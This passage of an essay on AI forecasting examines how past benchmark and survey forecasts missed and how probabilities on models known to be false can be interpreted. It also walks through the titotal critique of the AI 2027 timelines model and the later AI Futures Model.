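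Forecasters have also guessed too high, as with the numbers in AI 2027. The survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Naam argues that AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, although he calls many of the same forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as those on METR's suite, which is consistent with both kinds of error.

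Extrapolations of measured capability have more often been too low since 2024, while forecasts of how AI would change work or public opinion have more often been too high, with revenue the clear exception. The underestimates of capability may come largely from one event, the arrival of reasoning models, which would have made every trend fitted to earlier systems too low at once.

The survey shows that a run of such misses proves little. Five of its six medians in the table were too low, two of them only slightly. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of six medians would be too low in 11% of surveys. The errors are not independent, because the same few AI systems set the records on several benchmarks and also earn the revenue. If the errors are normally distributed and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, every number of low medians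 from zero to six is equally likely, and at least five are too low 29% of the time.

Forecasts made by different methods can also miss for the same reasons. Pimpale and colleagues' curve and the survey's respondents both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, by 6 and 7 points, and underestimated them on Cybench, by 16 and 20. Counting these as four separate results would overstate the evidence, since a hidden ceiling accounts for both misses on SWE-bench Verified and an unexpected jump in hacking ability accounts for both on Cybench. Published results are also biased towards large misses, because forecasters have more to report after a bad miss and often don't write about unremarkable forecasts that were about right.

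### One year ahead and five

Most of these forecasts were for a year ahead or less, while the disputed questions concern the 2030s. One curve might grow by a steady 3 doublings a year, while another starts at the same rate but its rate rises by half a doubling per year each year. After one year the second is only a quarter of a doubling ahead, which is well within the usual error of a single time horizon, so either curve would have given excellent forecasts for that year. After five years the second is ahead by 6.25 doublings, a factor of 76.

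Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say a major weakness of forecasting from time horizons is that people who disagree about how strongly growth accelerates reach vastly different conclusions from the same chart. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift is closer to the question they care about but harder to measure. Because they changed methods, the record of their earlier forecasts is weaker evidence of how accurate the new ones will be.

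Respondents to the AI Digest survey also disagreed about the long run. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The year of benchmark results therefore provided almost no evidence about which group was right about the decade.

A forecaster who is accurate one year may not be accurate the next. Cotra finished third of the 421 forecasters for 2025, but she soon had to raise her time-horizon forecast for 2026 far above her original median.

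## What can be claimed from a model known to be false

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published the forecasting model behind its AI 2027 scenario. The forecasters gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They later wrote that they don't think this curve is exactly correct. That looks inconsistent:

1. The probability of a model is the probability that it is true.
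2. The forecasters are sure that this curve is false.
3. They should therefore give it a probability of zero.

The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem, and it arises whenever someone assigns probabilities to growth curves. The second premise is hard to deny, because no real record would follow a 10% rule exactly. So either the 40% means something other than the probability that the curve is true, or the forecaster should report something else.

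### The probability of being closest to the truth

A false curve can still be closer to the truth than its rivals. Vassend interprets a 40% probability for a curve as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those on the list. This interpretation is consistent with the large-sample results of Berk and of Kleijn and van der Vaart. Jewson lists those results alongside 2013 work by Stephen Walker.

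Bayes' rule doesn't calculate this probability. In the earlier example, 56 heads in 100 tosses gave the 0.6 model a posterior probability of 99.2% against the 0.4 model. That figure is based on how likely the tosses would be if the coin landed heads exactly 60% of the time. But the 0.6 model is the closer of the two for any coin that lands heads more than half the time, even one that lands heads 51% of the time. A forecaster who began by treating all heads probabilities as equally likely should be only 88% sure that the 0.6 model is closer.

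The forecaster could get the 88% only from a larger model that contains the true coin. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) discusses this as one of Walker's remedies for misspecification, but notes that the larger the model, the harder it is to write down a prior that represents anyone's actual beliefs. If the prior doesn't represent beliefs, it is questionable whether the posterior does, except possibly when the sample is very large. The larger model of a coin has one unknown number, but a larger model of AI progress would have to cover practically every path that capabilities could take, and 27 releases are not a large sample.

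Even a correct probability that a model is the closest candidate doesn't tell us how likely an outcome is. In the example from the first section, weights of 75% on a steady curve and 25% on an accelerating one gave a 20-point rise in the ECI a probability of 0.325. If the weights are only probabilities of being closest, the real chance of that rise could be 0.9 whichever curve is closer.

### Models as tools to check and replace

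Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, reject the idea that a posterior probability measures belief in a model. They observe that every model used in social science is false, and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them. The scientist knows this, but the calculation assumes that one of the parameter values is the exact and complete truth. They call this mismatch the Bayesian principal–agent problem, after the economic problem of getting an agent to serve the interests of the person who hired them.

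On their account, the statistician uses Bayes' rule to work out what follows from a model's assumptions, then compares those consequences with data. The statistician checks whether records simulated from the fitted model look like the real record, whether the model agrees with data not used to fit it, and whether the supposedly random errors show a pattern. A failed check indicates what to change in the model.

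Their example is a study of how income affects voting in American states. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed it fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election that model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

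The same kind of check works on the earlier seven-year example, in which the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4. With 20 evenly spread systems, the last three lie on average about 0.8 doublings above the fitted straight line. Fewer than 1 in 100 records simulated from that line end with three systems so far above it. The posterior did not reveal this misfit, because it only compared the line with a model that fitted worse.

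Model checking is less useful to a forecaster who has several curves that fit about equally well, such as Moss's four, and still needs a probability for 2031. A forecaster who tries enough checks will also find a failure by chance, as with the search for a break date. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped. AI forecasters can still learn from that philosophy that the 40% is an intermediate result, and that they have to decide separately how far to believe it.

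### Probability for models nobody has listed

A forecaster can also reserve some probability for the possibility that the truth isn't on the list of candidate models, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule can't update this probability properly, because a hypothesis nobody has specified doesn't imply any particular probability for the data.

Suppose two listed curves have a prior probability of 40% each and the catch-all has 20%. A new AI system then scores far above expectations, and the curves gave that score densities of 0.02 and 0.01. If the catch-all gave it a density of 0.001, the catch-all's posterior probability is 2%. If the density was 0.1, the posterior probability is 63%. The odds between the two listed curves are 2 to 1 in either case, so the forecaster can still tell which curve fits the result better, but how much to trust either curve depends on the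 density assigned to the catch-all.

The catch-all for unlisted models gives no forecast. Suppose it has 20% of the weight, and the listed curves together give a 20-point rise a probability of 0.325. The overall probability of that rise could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.46, depending on what probability the catch-all is assumed to give it. The forecaster can fill the gap with a deliberately vague distribution, which at least gains weight after a surprise, but that distribution is then another listed model and can also be wrong.

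In practice, forecasters use judgement to allow for a model's errors. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland moves the model's median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and in December 2025 he thought this had brought him closer to the truth.

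Both adjustments assume that the model's unknown errors mostly make its forecast of AI's arrival too early. By November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues expected AI to outperform human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the second adjustment moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Past errors in one direction are weak evidence about the direction of the next, so widening the forecast on both sides would have been safer than moving its centre.

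### Reporting a range of probabilities

Theories of imprecise probability represent belief with a set of distributions instead of one. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the steady curve's probability is between 10% and 90%. If the 20-point rise happens, it favours the accelerating curve by 3.5 to 1, and applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the set gives a range of 3% to 72%, so the forecaster has learned something without claiming a precise prior. But a forecaster who expresses complete ignorance with a range of 0% to 100% can't learn this way, because the range stays the same whatever happens.

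Widening the priors doesn't help with misspecification if every distribution in the set is still a mixture of the same two false curves. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory for learners whose hypotheses don't include the true process. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "the time horizon will at least double every year" can be true even though every exact curve is false. A forecaster can therefore give it a probability of 40% in the ordinary sense, which removes the second premise of the puzzle.

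The planner acts on such hypotheses by choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result across the set. A planner who updates each distribution separately after an observation may abandon a plan that was best beforehand. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by also tracking the probability each distribution gave to the observation and the result the plan would have had if something else had happened.

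The forecaster still has to choose the set, and its limits matter a great deal under a worst-case rule. Suppose safeguards cost 10 and prevent a loss of 100 if capabilities jump. If the probability of a jump is between 2% and 30%, the worst expected loss without safeguards is 30, so the planner buys them. If the range is 2% to 9%, the worst expected loss is 9, so the planner doesn't. The decision depends entirely on the upper limit, which is a judgement much like the choice of a prior. Broad hypotheses are more likely to be true because they rule out less, but this also makes them less informative. For example, knowing that horizons will at least double every year doesn't give the probability that they will grow eightfold.

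### The AI 2027 timelines model

The dispute over the AI 2027 model shows how these questions arise in a real forecast. The model uses two methods to forecast when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler method extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon to estimate when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months. The forecasters split most of the probability about equally between exponential and superexponential growth, and gave about 10% to slower growth. They then shortened the resulting timeline to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

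On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the previous one. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}.$$

The horizon becomes infinite in about January 2029. The formula is the same as the earlier singularity curve, $A(T-t)^{-c}$, with $c$ about 6.6. The choice of curve matters more than the disagreement over the required horizon, as these times show, before any speed-up of research:

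| Required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

The second method, which the forecasters preferred, first estimates when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench. It then extends the time horizon to about half a month of work and adds estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as the one between test tasks and large, messy codebases.

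In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project paid him $500 for the mistakes he found and later published a detailed reply. The two sides disagreed about how well the model fits the past, how probable superexponential growth is, and how a forecast like this should be presented. Evidence that settles one of these disagreements often does little to settle the others.

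### Fit to the past

Titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research had been going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3–30%. With this speed-up included, the superexponential curve also fit METR's past horizons poorly.

Most of the mismatch came from a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two multipliers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of the increases above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and this gives a multiplier of about 1.9. The mistaken version also fell below 1 when extrapolated into the past, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down.

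Correcting the bug moved the median date back by nine months. All the corrections and improvements prompted by critiques from titotal and another reader moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project rightly argues that 30% is still high enough to take seriously, but the model did not justify much confidence in its original date, since its median moved by more than two years when people checked the code.

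With the bug corrected, the superexponential curve matches past horizons much better, and the exponential curve fits the earliest systems worse. The AI Futures Project admits that this was partly luck, because it hadn't tested the fit before publishing. A good fit also doesn't favour this particular curve. Titotal fitted it and another accelerating curve with three parameters to METR's data and found a negligible difference in fit, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this point, so neither side thinks past data can settle the long-range forecast.

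### The prior for superexponential growth

If the data can't show which curve to use, the 40–45% has to come from arguments about AI. The AI Futures Project withdrew one of its original arguments, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal had pointed out that a shrinking delay makes recent progress look faster than it is.

The main remaining argument, from Kwa and colleagues' paper, is that growth must eventually become faster than exponential because a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite horizon. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist replied that a finite system will always have a finite horizon. He estimated that a software engineer does about 10 years of actual programming in a 40-year career, so an AI with a 10-year horizon would already be superhuman. Chess programs likewise passed the best human players long ago and have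 kept improving at a steady rate.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. People and AI systems both achieve more as they spend longer on a task. The AI begins with a head start $D$, but people gain $h$ per hour and the AI only $a$, so people catch up after

$$t^*=\frac{D}{h-a}$$

hours, which is the AI's horizon. If $D$ is 10 and $h$ is 1, the horizon is 20 hours when $a$ is 0.5 and 100 hours when it is 0.9. Once $a$ reaches 1, people never catch up, and the horizon is infinite although the AI's abilities are finite. The physicist doubted the straight lines, because in practice AI results tend to rise with the logarithm of computing effort and then level off.

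Kokotajlo's model shows that an infinite horizon makes sense if it means that AI never falls behind people on longer tasks, but it doesn't show when growth starts to accelerate. The AI Futures Project concedes that the trend could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though it thinks this unlikely. Another commenter pointed to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which remained exponential even though better computers helped engineers design better chips.

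The Project also argues that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can manage a 1,000-year project should need little more to manage a 2,000-year one. Titotal calculated that, on the published curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks even without any help from AI, and he couldn't see what ordinary research would change so quickly. To test his own intuitions, Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be before working out what his estimates meant for the curve. They implied that it accelerates too early, at short horizons.

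Some kind of faster-than-exponential growth could occur, so it makes sense to give it a probability of 45% even if every model of it is false. But the published model represented all such growth with a single rate of acceleration. In an update soon afterwards, Lifland made the rate uncertain and allowed acceleration to begin later. That is a better use of the 45%, because someone can think acceleration is likely without accepting that a singularity will happen in January 2029.

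### How to present a forecast

Titotal also objected that the model looked more rigorous than it was. A widely shared graph showed a curve passing through METR's data and on to 2027, but the forecasters had drawn it separately instead of taking it from the model. They also fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, choosing its ceiling by judgement, but their simulations used each forecaster's own estimated dates. The S-curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

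The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph, clarified the description of RE-Bench and added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It denied misrepresenting the code. It also pointed out that the graph had shown faster growth in 2025 than the model's central forecast, so comparing new AI systems with the graph had understated the support for early dates. That defence addresses the charge of exaggeration, but readers still couldn't tell which model the new results supported.

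Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the model as the "least bad" one available. One reader replied that a forecast built on intuitive choices is a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation, even if nobody has a better forecast. Another thought the model should be used to check that its authors' wider view of AI didn't contradict known trends. Used that way, the model can show that 2027 is possible, but its median date is weak evidence by itself.

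### The December 2025 replacement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a new model, usually called the AI Futures Model. It drops RE-Bench and makes the time horizon depend on computing power and better algorithms instead of calendar time. It also allows growth in computing power and staff to slow, and estimates separately how AI improves at coding and at choosing which experiments to run.

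The old model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. Most of the change came from modeling differently how AI speeds up research, which moved the forecasts more than the new evidence from 2025 did. The error from choosing the wrong model was therefore larger than the uncertainty that new data had so far resolved.

The replacement still depends heavily on the disputed curve. When one reader set every doubling of the horizon to be equally hard, the forecast date for fully automated coding moved to 2042. Titotal had objected to fitting many parameters to about a dozen data points, and the AI Futures Project had replied that leaving a factor out only means adjusting for it by intuition later. Both points are reasonable, and a simple model helps show which factors matter. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has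 published a simplified version.

### Deciding with a bad model

Titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual justification or a demonstrated fit to data before anyone bases life decisions on it. He recommends plans that would work out acceptably under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland replies that people have to decide anyway. Someone who goes to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for benefits spread over a career. People who ignore AI because it is too speculative are in effect assuming that it will arrive late, while those who avoid long commitments are assuming that it may arrive soon. "Extreme uncertainty" is also too vague to determine which plan is best, because an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next 1,000 years would justify very different plans from a substantial chance this decade.

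A plan that suits every timeline may not exist. In a response to titotal, someone who works on AI governance argued that the best preparations for advanced AI within a few years differ sharply from those for advanced AI decades away, so a compromise could work badly in both cases.

These arguments show that a decision needs some estimate, but the estimate need not come from this model. A bad model is worse than none if it leads someone to a decision that a rough guess would have avoided. Suppose a student would guess a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and will leave university if the chance is above 40%. The student leaves after seeing the published model's estimate of 55%, but would have stayed after seeing the corrected estimate of 30%. The risk is greatest for readers who can't examine the code and who take detailed graphs as a sign of accuracy.

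A published model has an advantage over an intuition because other people can find its mistakes, as titotal did within three months, and the mistakes can then be corrected. But this benefit comes only after someone has checked the model, which is a good reason to give a new one little weight at first.

Even forecasters who know a model's weaknesses can rely on it too much. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed that the new model's dates were later than his own sense of where AI was heading. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. Over the next eleven months he moved his forecasts earlier three times.
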